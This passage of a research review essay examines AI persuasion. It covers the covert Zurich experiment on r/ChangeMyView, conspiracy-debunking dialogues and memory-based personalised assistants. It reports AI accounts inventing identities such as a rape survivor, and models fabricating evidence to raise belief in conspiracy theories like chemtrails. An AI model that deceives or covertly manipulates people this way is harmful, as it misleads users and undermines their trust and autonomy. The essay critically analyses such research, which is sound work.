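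Such errors reduce what a persuader can gain from a profile. In the earlier example with two groups and two messages, the 3-point gain from perfect knowledge would fall to 2.1 points if the persuader identified the group correctly 84.6% of the time, and to 1.6 points at 76%. Errors are also more likely in profiles with several attributes. If a model gets each of five attributes right 84.6% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only 43% of its profiles will be entirely correct. A persuader can reduce the effect of these errors by ignoring doubtful guesses. The *GraphProfiler* prompt, for example, allows the model to answer "Unknown" and includes a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

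### How the Zurich experiment worked

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the post. If a reply leads the poster to reconsider or modify their view, they award it a delta (∆).

The researchers described their experiment in an unsigned extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred. In the community-styled condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

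First, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 to answer. The system then assigned the remaining posts to conditions, balancing them by topic and reading difficulty. For posts in the personalised condition, a model wrote a profile from the author's last 100 posts and comments.

The AI next wrote 16 candidate replies. In the generic and personalised conditions, these came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all since surpassed by newer models. A language model then judged the replies in pairs in a four-round knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful or unethical content, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

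### The effect of the profiles

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and discarded those no longer online, which left 478. The table shows how many comments earned a delta.

| Author of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with an inferred profile | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI without a profile | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
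| Humans | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalisation gain was 1.2 percentage points. The abstract does not give the size of each group, but three equal groups would have about 159 posts each. The gain would then amount to two deltas, with about 29 for the personalised comments and 27 for the generic ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.180 × 0.820 / 159 + 0.168 × 0.832 / 159) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +10 points.

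The experiment therefore provides no evidence that profiles made the AI more persuasive, but the profiles could still have helped. With equal groups, they raised the odds of a delta by an estimated 9%, with an interval from about −39% to +94%. That interval includes the 49% gain Salvi and colleagues estimated in their debates. An experiment this small could reliably detect a gain only if the profiles raised the success rate from 17% to about 30%.

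The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reported that the personalised comments scored far higher than nearly all human commenters. This accurately reflects the preliminary findings, which put the personalised comments in the 99th percentile of regular users. But the article left out that the generic comments were in the 98th percentile, so readers would naturally have credited the personal details with the high score.

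The generic AI also had a good deal of information about its targets, because people on r/ChangeMyView usually explain why they hold their opinion, and it could answer those reasons directly. The experiment therefore measured only how much more persuasive the AI became when it had five guessed attributes in addition to the target's own argument. The guesses may also have been poor. The abstract reports no test of their accuracy, and the researchers could not have asked the anonymous posters to confirm them without revealing the experiment.

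Training on successful comments appears to have made the AI less persuasive. With equal groups, community-styled comments earned deltas 7.8 percentage points less often than generic ones (interval about 0.5 to 15 points). The training may not explain the whole difference, because the generic comments also drew on Claude and Llama.

### Deleted posts and the choice of drafts

The discarded posts made up 55% of the total. People could delete their posts after reading the AI's reply, so the remaining posts may not form three comparable groups, even though the original assignment was random. Suppose ten people in the personalised condition were persuaded, felt embarrassed about their original opinion and deleted their posts. If they had left their posts up and awarded deltas, the success rate would have been 23% instead of 18%. That change is four times as large as the measured gain. The abstract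 does not report how many posts disappeared in each condition.

The deletions may also have inflated the AI's overall success. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that 1,783 AI comments earned 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. That is less than half the rate reported in the abstract for generic comments, though still almost three times the human rate. If the groups were equal in size, the 478 analysed posts would account for only about 70 of those deltas. The rest may have come from discarded posts, later comments or people other than the original author.

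The tournament gave the generic condition a strong comment, the best of 16 drafts in the judge's opinion, which makes the test of personalisation harder and more realistic. But the judge was a language model, and it is not clear from the abstract whether it had access to the original poster's profile. If it picked the reply that would persuade a typical reader, it may have eliminated the drafts that best suited the poster.

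### The human baseline

The researchers took the 2.7% figure for humans from comments that users had chosen to write, presumably including many hasty ones, rather than from people randomly assigned to reply. The AI skipped posts about recent events, and the researchers discarded deleted posts, but it is unclear from the abstract whether they made the same exclusions for humans. If they didn't, part of the gap could come from differences in the posts rather than in the replies.

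The AI's advantage remained when the researchers accounted for how quickly each comment appeared, and the generic comments outperformed 96% of users with a long record of earning deltas. Those experts are a much better comparison than the average commenter, but they still chose which posts to answer. The Atlantic also pointed out that some of the "human" comments may have come from people using AI.

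Later experiments make it more credible that AI is more persuasive than humans. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

### What a delta measures

A delta is awarded publicly, so it means more than a private survey answer, but it can mark only a small concession. In an example from the forum included in the abstract, someone argued that teachers of subjects with staff shortages should earn more. They awarded one delta to a commenter who had made them consider new factors and another to someone who argued for paying all teachers more. Neither delta shows that they had abandoned their original view. Some people may also award deltas out of politeness, since the forum exists to reward changes of mind. The researchers did not ask people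 later whether their new opinions had lasted.

People on r/ChangeMyView have also asked for counterarguments, so their reactions may not generalize to covert persuasion elsewhere. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested a less receptive situation with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

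The covert chatbot had to wait for the policy to come up, so it probably had fewer chances to argue. Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracy because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. The same caution applies to the Reddit results because every target had started a debate. Kalla's experiment did not compare the covert chatbot with one that lacked information about the target, so it does not show whether personalisation made the chatbot more persuasive.

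### Invented people

Besides adapting arguments to its readers, the AI posed as people with experience relevant to the subject. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several examples. Under a post about sexual violence against men, one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

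Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a planned prompt that prohibited deception about facts and real events but let the model "make up a persona" and describe past experiences. Willison argues that this undermines the comparison with humans, because a commenter who can invent a life story might be more persuasive than one who sticks to the truth, whether human or AI. The argument is good, although human users can lie too. To separate the effect of invented experiences from the effect of AI authorship, researchers would need to test the same AI without invented experiences.

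Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. They used a language model to label the comments and checked a sample of its identity labels themselves. The model labelled 42.9% of the comments as claiming an identity or experience for the writer. Claims of direct personal experience appeared in 64.7%, a much higher share than in earlier studies of human comments on the forum.

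The analysis also found references to the reader's identity in 46.1% of comments, but this is a poor measure of personalisation. The labelled references include "teenagers" in a reply about teenagers seeking mental health diagnoses, and "Europeans" in one about relations between the US and Europe. An AI could use either word after reading only the post.

If the invented identities were persuasive, they may have made the profiles less useful. A generic AI that read a post about sexual assault could already claim to be a survivor, and knowing the poster's age and location might add little. But a profile could also help the AI invent someone the poster would trust, such as a person of the same age and politics. Part of any gain from personalisation would then come from a more convincing false identity rather than a better argument. The released comments are not labelled by experimental condition,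 so Jaidka and Ahmed could not test whether the AI invented different identities in personalised comments than in generic ones.

### The dispute over ethics

The researchers had applied to a University of Zurich ethics committee in April 2024 to study whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The university told Research Live that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The committee asked the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding, and the researchers did not tell the participants or moderators about the study. They also broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

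The plan also reportedly changed after the review. According to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, the committee had approved arguments based on values, but the experiment went beyond that. The Decoder reported that the moderators accused the researchers of adding personalisation without a new ethics review. If that is right, the committee never assessed the part of the experiment in which an AI inferred people's ethnicity and politics from their posting histories.

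The moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers emailed them. In Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, moderator Logan MacGregor recalls that the researchers answered questions openly and shared their list of accounts and their ethics documents. MacGregor thought they meant well, though most of the other moderators disagreed. The moderators complained to the university. MacGregor most wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, fearing that a journal article would encourage other researchers to experiment on the forum.

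On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment. They objected to the lack of consent and the false identities, and argued that researchers could study AI persuasion without experimenting on unwitting people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that they cited the example of OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

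In a note to the moderators, the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the experiment. They argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that forum users ask for arguments against their views. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. The university initially supported publication. In a reply quoted by Retraction Watch, it called the findings important and the risks to participants, such as trauma, very small, although it had given the principal investigator a formal warning.

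The strongest part of this defence is that a test of covert persuasion cannot tell its targets about the AI beforehand. But people who ask for counterarguments have not agreed to let an AI profile them or tell them invented stories about rape, and the manual checks evidently did not stop such stories. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst says research without prior consent may be acceptable if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. Researchers must also tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, and thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk.

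The researchers' covert profiling is especially hard to justify by the knowledge it could produce, because the experiment would probably have missed a modest benefit from it. Even if none of the 1,061 posts had disappeared, the experiment could have reliably detected a benefit only if profiling raised the success rate from 17% to about 25% or more.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He announced formal legal demands against the university and the research team, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers had earlier refused the moderators' request not to publish, but they then dropped their plans for a paper. They apologised to the forum's members and said they had permanently stopped using the data. One of them told a colleague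 that they were receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic.

The researchers wrote in their abstract that users never raised concerns that AI had generated the comments. But MacGregor had identified one of the accounts as a bot before becoming a moderator, took it for part of a foreign influence campaign, and did not report it. Reddit told Research Live that it had detected most of the accounts before the researchers revealed the experiment. It has since improved its detection tools, and by late May 2025 it was doing more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). The university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and contact online communities before experiments on their platforms begin.

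## A person's own stated reasons: dialogues about conspiracy beliefs

On Reddit, the AI guessed an author's characteristics from their posting history, but it could read their reasons for an opinion in the post itself. People with the same characteristics can hold the same belief for different reasons. Suppose two people believe that NASA faked the moon landings. Both are 52, live in Ohio and vote Republican. One thinks the flag in the photographs is waving, which would require wind. The other thinks that radiation in space would have killed the astronauts. A persuader who knows only their age, state and party has no reason to send them different messages. One who has read their reasons can explain the flag to the first and give the second figures on radiation.

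Which message works best seems more likely to depend on a person's stated reasons than on their demographics, because each reason suggests what evidence would answer it. But those reasons may not be what sustains the belief. According to a popular theory in psychology, people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs such as certainty, control or a sense of being unique, and ignore evidence against them. If so, even a perfect answer to someone's stated reason would do little to change their mind.

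### How the conspiracy dialogues worked

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this in two experiments with American adults, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*). They suspected that standard rebuttals fail because two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence, and because committed believers often know more about the theory than the people who argue with them.

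Participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then explained which evidence or events had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in the sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory and rated their confidence at 50 or higher.

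Next, the researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants in the first experiment to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The other 40% talked to it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. For the conspiracy conversations, the researchers gave the model each person's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The person's written reasons were also the first message of the chat, so the AI answered them from its first reply. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same sentence again.

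The replies could be very specific. *Just the Facts*, a follow-up study (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), quotes claims that AI models made in such dialogues, including that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. This is a good answer for someone who thinks the flag is waving, but it doesn't address a concern about radiation.

### Effects on belief

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group (interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). In both, belief fell by about a fifth among people who discussed their theory. Most of them still did not reject the theory. In the first experiment, 27% ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

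The standardised differences were 1.15 and 0.79, compared with an average of 0.16 for earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs. Part of this gap comes from the choice of participants. Everyone started in the upper half of the scale, so their ratings were close together, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of only about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same changes would give standardised differences of about 0.7 and 0.5, which are still unusually large.

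The researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return towards the original belief. Even if the 14% who did not respond had all gone back to their first rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Participants also came to believe less in conspiracy theories they had not discussed. In the first experiment, they rated 15 popular theories before the conversation. Among the other theories they had believed, average belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group, and a difference of about 5 points remained after two months. The AI had never seen participants' reasons for believing these other theories, so it cannot have reduced belief in them by answering those reasons. People may have become more sceptical of conspiracy theories in general, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce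 Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such conversations did not give people a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones.

A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims the AI made in a set of example conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. In about 1% of cases, participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments. The AI did not significantly reduce belief in these cases, but there were too few of them to learn much about how reliably it recognises a true conspiracy.

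In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the article, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. According to this notice, the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and approximate size. They corrected the public dataset, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in September 2026. It now covers 2,094 people (samples of 748 and 1,346) instead of 2,190, and still shows a fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The exact figures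 above come from the original analysis, so the corrected ones may differ slightly, but the main finding looks secure.

### Does fitting the reply to the reason matter?

The control group in the 2024 experiments talked about pets, firefighters or healthcare, so the results show that a tailored argument works much better than no argument, but not how much the tailoring adds. Measuring that would have required a group that received a good rebuttal of the same theory from an AI that had not seen their reasons. If such a rebuttal had lowered belief by 12 points, tailoring would account for only about 5 points of the 16.8-point effect in the first experiment.

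False personalisation would be another useful control. Each believer could read a reply that the AI had written for someone who believed the same theory for different reasons. For example, someone who doubted the moon landings because of radiation would read a good explanation of why the flag moved.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues used a different method to examine the parts of the dialogue. They randomly assigned 1,290 conspiracy believers to the original treatment or to one of seven versions, each with a single change. The AI was a GPT-4 model.

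| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original treatment | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Rated sentence left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
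| First rating came before people described their evidence | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Only the version without facts clearly weakened the effect. The other changes may still have mattered somewhat, because the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the original effect.

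One of these versions helps answer the objection that stated reasons are mere excuses. In the original procedure, the sentence people rated often included their evidence, so someone could rate it lower after learning about the flag's rod and still be certain that NASA faked the landings. But belief fell just as far in the version where the sentence named only the theory. Answering people's reasons, or at least presenting evidence on the subject, therefore seems to weaken the belief itself.

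In a second experiment with 903 believers and a newer model, GPT-5.2, some people received one tailored message instead of a conversation. Compared with a control chat, the message lowered belief by 10.3 points and the full dialogue by 13.1, so the message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). The AI wrote the message using only what people had written beforehand, so whatever it learned during the conversation added no more than a few points.

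All of these versions kept the tailoring, since even the single message responded to the participant's own belief. Costello and colleagues indirectly acknowledge this by listing personalisation among the features that future experiments should vary. Participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts and logic and how it addressed their claims, but they had never seen an untailored rebuttal, so they could not know whether one would have convinced them equally well.

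The version without facts shows that knowing what someone believes is not enough to produce the full effect. The AI still discussed the person's own theory and said it was false, but relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. For example, it asked people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and first responders. It built as much rapport as the original treatment but had about a third of the effect. Stated reasons therefore seem useful mainly for selecting evidence. It is still unknown how well the same evidence would work if the AI had to guess the reasons.

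### Comparisons with untailored messages

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) came closer to making the missing comparison. In two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, tailored conversations lowered belief more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. But such a statement contains no evidence, and the earlier experiment had shown that evidence matters a great deal. A fair comparison would use a generic message that presents the best evidence against the claim, written without knowledge of the person's version of it.

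Hopkins and colleagues also compared tailoring based on information with tailoring based on the person's values, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence that once an AI is addressing a particular claim, framing the answer around the person's values adds little.

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) used a stronger static comparison in a randomised trial on parents' intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Parents talked to one of two chatbots, read standard public health material, or received no message. Compared with reading the material, the odds of wanting further information were 52% higher with one chatbot (interval 21% lower to 193% higher) and 2% higher with the other (42% lower to 80% higher). These intervals are consistent with a large advantage or none. The chatbots also differed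 from the material in format and author as well as tailoring, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of knowing a parent's concerns.

Research on ordinary rebuttals indirectly supports being specific. An analysis by Stasielowicz, reported by PsyPost, found that examining the dates, timelines and numbers in a conspiracy theory works better than encouraging general scepticism. However, a rebuttal can be specific to a theory without being specific to a person. One page could explain both the flag and the radiation, and each reader could use the part they needed. Tailoring would then save reading time, and would matter most when people believe a theory for many different reasons or will read only a few sentences.

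Somewhat better evidence suggests that demographic data would be of little use here. In *Just the Facts*, the effect did not differ significantly by age, education, religiosity or party. It did differ between women and men, but that difference did not appear in the other experiments. This makes it hard to predict from a voter file who will change their mind. Different groups may still need different arguments, because the AI had already adapted its replies to each person, which may have removed differences in the effect between groups.

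### Replications with other labels and topics

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked whether people are persuaded by the arguments or by the fact that a machine makes them. They had 955 people chat with GPT-4o, described as either an AI or an expert. The label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. The study had no control group without persuasion, so part of these drops may be ordinary drift between the two ratings.

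In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, an independent team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) got a different result for the label. They argued that many of the original participants had discussed subjects that hardly affected their lives. The most common was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, while only about 8% chose a theory about health. In their experiment, everyone in the treatment groups discussed a theory about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.9 points relative to the control group when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a person.

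The AI had the same prompt under both labels, so the difference is not due to how much it knew about the target. Some of the difference may arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and suspicious people may also be harder to persuade. These people were similar to the others in initial beliefs, age and education, but the researchers could not check how persuadable they were.

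The method may also work before a theory has had time to spread. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon have used chatbots to counter conspiracy theories that were still emerging.

### Using the same method to spread false beliefs

An AI that knows why someone half-believes a theory can also use those reasons to strengthen the belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each to an AI that argued for or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed by further training. This version raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when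 arguing against. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

One conversation with the ordinary model shows how this can happen. A participant had written that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour, and rated the claim at 49. GPT-4o supported this suspicion with invented evidence. The participant replied that it "looks like it affects more than behavior", which gave the AI a broader suspicion to build on. The participant later wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power" and gave the claim a final rating of 99. In a second conversation, GPT-4o corrected its false claims and explained that the visible trails are contrails, condensation from aircraft engines. The rating dropped to 10.

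When the AI without safeguards argued for a theory, 7% of participants shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 16% when it argued against one. In the first experiment, corrections lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, leaving people about 6 points below where they had started. Because the researchers corrected the false claims straight away, they could not find out whether the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted for two months, as the effects of debunking did.

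Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect in favour of conspiracy theories to 4.6 points but barely changed its effect against them, which was 11.0 points. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory at all. When it did argue, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. This is manipulation in the sense of misrepresenting information, even though each claim might pass a fact-check on its own.

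The last experiment tested four leading models from early 2026 and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 was also instructed to raise belief, but it mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer's choices can therefore greatly affect what happens when someone asks a model to mislead people.

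People were more cautious about what they would say in public. After conversations with Claude or Grok in favour of a conspiracy theory, the share willing to post in support of it rose by about 9 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. Conversations against a theory lowered that share by 24 points.

All these AIs worked from a theory that the participant had chosen and described. The experiments show that the method works for false claims as well as true ones. They do not show how much of its effect comes from knowing the person's reasons, because Costello and colleagues did not test a generic argument for the same theory.

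### Short-term measures and volunteer samples

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticise this field for relying on ratings taken just before and after a conversation. They see persuasion as a longer process that includes behaviour and how people look for information. They also object that participants in the same condition do not get the same treatment, because each person's replies change what the chatbot writes next.

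The two-month follow-up answers the first objection well for belief, although it covers only one of the experiments. The evidence on behaviour is weaker. In the second 2024 experiment, people became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but the researchers did not check whether they did so. As for the second objection, random assignment still gives a valid estimate of the average effect of having such a conversation, but it does not show which replies produced the effect or what happened to people who resisted.

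Wardle and colleagues looked for resistance in the transcripts of the 2024 dialogues. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive. One complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows", and another was "not as quick to trust official government sources" as the AI seemed to be. The second reply suggests a limit to tailoring. If someone distrusts every source the AI can cite, answering their evidence more precisely will not help much. The AI would need to address the distrust, which people may not mention when asked for their evidence.

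The participants were also paid volunteers from online survey panels, who may be more open to argument than the most committed believers. Costello and colleagues reply in *Just the Facts* that people signed up without knowing the study was about conspiracy theories, and that few left when they found out. The dialogue also reduced belief among people strongly attached to their theory. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 7.3 points more among those who said most or all of the people close to them agreed with the theory, and by 9.8 points more among those who considered it very important to their worldview.

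This reply is a good answer to the concern that the topic attracted unusual people, but a weaker answer to the concern that survey panels attract them. Someone who regularly organises protests about vaccines, for example, may never join a panel. The 2024 article also concedes that many entrenched believers are unlikely to talk to such a chatbot.

### What a chatbot learns during a conversation

The conspiracy dialogues matter for every experiment that compares a personalised chatbot with a generic one, because people who disagree with a chatbot usually explain why. After one reply, a chatbot that started with no personal data may have the person's main objection, which could be more useful than their age and party. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies how people respond to media technology, makes a similar point in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers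 find*. He says a chatbot's answer is so specific to the user's question that it "seems very tailored", even if the chatbot has no other information about the user.

An experiment can understate the value of personal information if the AI that starts without it can learn it during the conversation. Suppose an AI sends three messages, and each moves the person by 4 points if it answers their actual reason and by 2 points if it doesn't. An AI that knows the reason from the start moves the person 12 points. An AI that starts with a generic message and learns the reason from the reply moves them 2 points with the first message and 4 with each of the other two, for a total of 10. The measured gain from personalisation is 2 points. If the second AI could not learn the reason, it would move the person only 6 points, and the measured gain would be 6.

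Such leakage matters most for stated reasons, because people normally reveal them when they argue. They are less likely to mention their age or income, although a model may guess these from how they write. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models people's written reasons in advance, but the other models could still learn much of this information during the conversation. The generic chatbot in Xi and colleagues' experiment could do the same.

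Leakage cannot explain every small result. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, and in Argyle and colleagues' comparison of single messages, the generic AI could not learn anything from its readers. These experiments suggest that demographic data add little even when an AI has no other way to learn about the target, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of knowing a person's stated reasons.

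Researchers could measure the value of reasons without leakage by collecting everyone's reasons in advance and then sending each person one message, written with or without access to those reasons. To test reasons in a longer conversation, they would have to stop the generic AI from responding to what people write, which removes more than its knowledge about them, as it did in Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment.

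Keeping personal data private may protect people less than it seems to if they talk with a chatbot, because they will supply the most relevant information themselves. A campaign that cannot buy someone's profile can have a chatbot ask what they think and why, and many people will answer. The target does have to take part in a conversation, which an advertiser with a stored profile does not need.

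## Assistants that remember the user or sense their state

A chatbot can learn someone's reasons during a conversation, but without a memory it loses them when the conversation ends. Commercial assistants now keep such information. ChatGPT's "custom instructions" let users write down facts about themselves, and Google's Gemini has a similar feature, "personal context". ChatGPT and Claude also store memories about their users, as Yazan and colleagues note. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes a ChatGPT feature, introduced in June 2026, that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories".

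A provider can use what an assistant has stored about a user without retraining the model, by adding it to the context window, the text a model reads before it replies. Experimenters do much the same when they add someone's age and party to a prompt. Memory could still matter more than a list of demographic facts, because people tell an assistant about their worries, plans and reasons, which are more likely to affect which argument works on them. An assistant with memory would have a person's reasons available from the start of every later conversation on the subject. It could also record which arguments had failed, which a campaign that sends someone a single message can't easily find out.

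### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, a trial at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. On the third day, people talked about setting boundaries with someone in their life, and on the fifth they planned a difficult conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no memory, one with summaries of earlier sessions or one with an intake survey.

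The survey took about 26 minutes and covered personality, moral values, politics, recent life events, goals and hobbies. A model rewrote the answers in everyday language, turning a high score for "need for cognition" into "likes mental challenges". For the memory group, a model updated the summary after each session, with instructions to record details as specific as a fond childhood memory of eating fondue. Both personalised chatbots had instructions to use relevant details without revealing that they had this information. People rated these chatbots 0.8 to 0.9 points more personalised on a seven-point scale.

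After each session, people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they would act on the advice. After the first session, this rating was 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the survey group than in the group without personalisation. On a 100-point scale, these differences would be about 6 points.

Akbulut and colleagues report them as effect sizes of d = −0.35 and −0.41. They divided by the variation left after their statistical model had accounted for stable differences between people. The usual calculation divides by the total variation and gives smaller effects, about −0.23 and −0.26.

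Memory can't explain the memory group's result, because the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. It did have the same personalisation instructions as the survey chatbot: the user's personal context was available, very few replies should be generic, and the model must cite the personal facts it was using in its reasoning. With no facts to cite, the model may have made presumptuous guesses or given advice that was too narrow, though the researchers tested neither explanation. The published prompt for the personalised chatbots also had an instruction to match the user's tone, which the other prompt lacked. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the different instructions may explain the gap.

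The same explanation could apply to the survey group, whose gap was only 0.05 points larger. If the instructions alone lowered the rating by about a third of a point, the survey information had almost no additional effect on the first day. To separate the effects of the instructions and the information, the researchers would have needed a fourth group whose chatbot had the personalisation instructions but no personal information on any of the five days.

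The later sessions provide a partial substitute, because by the fifth day the memory chatbot had a summary of four conversations. If the summary had made people more willing to follow its advice, the memory group should have caught up with the group without personalisation. It caught up by only 0.02 points per session, or about 0.08 over the whole trial, with a rough 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.28. Memory therefore had little effect on whether people said they would take the advice.

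### Suggestions for using a paperclip

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would rely too much on an AI after five days with a personalised chatbot. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. The researchers promised ten cents for each valid use and another $2 if all were valid. An AI window showed 20 suggestions, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal.

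On average, the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation, and the survey group accepted 0.17 more. Neither difference was significant, and the intervals rule out increases of much more than half a suggestion. The measure is a little noisy because some of the "impossible" uses are debatable. For example, a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle.

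In an exploratory test, the memory group accepted 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions (d = 0.17, P = 0.027). Chance could easily produce one such result among the many outcomes in this trial. Even if the effect is real, accepting plausible suggestions was a sensible way to earn the bonus. Everyone also received the same suggestions, so the task measured whether earlier conversations made people more receptive to AI in general, not whether a personalised suggestion was more convincing.

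Memory may have had a clearer effect on what people told the chatbot. The personal disclosures the researchers counted rose by about 0.16 per session without personalisation and by 0.25 with memory. This was also an exploratory result, and people in the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If the result holds up, an assistant with memory would gather personal information faster as well as keep it longer.

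### Advice, reliance and opinion

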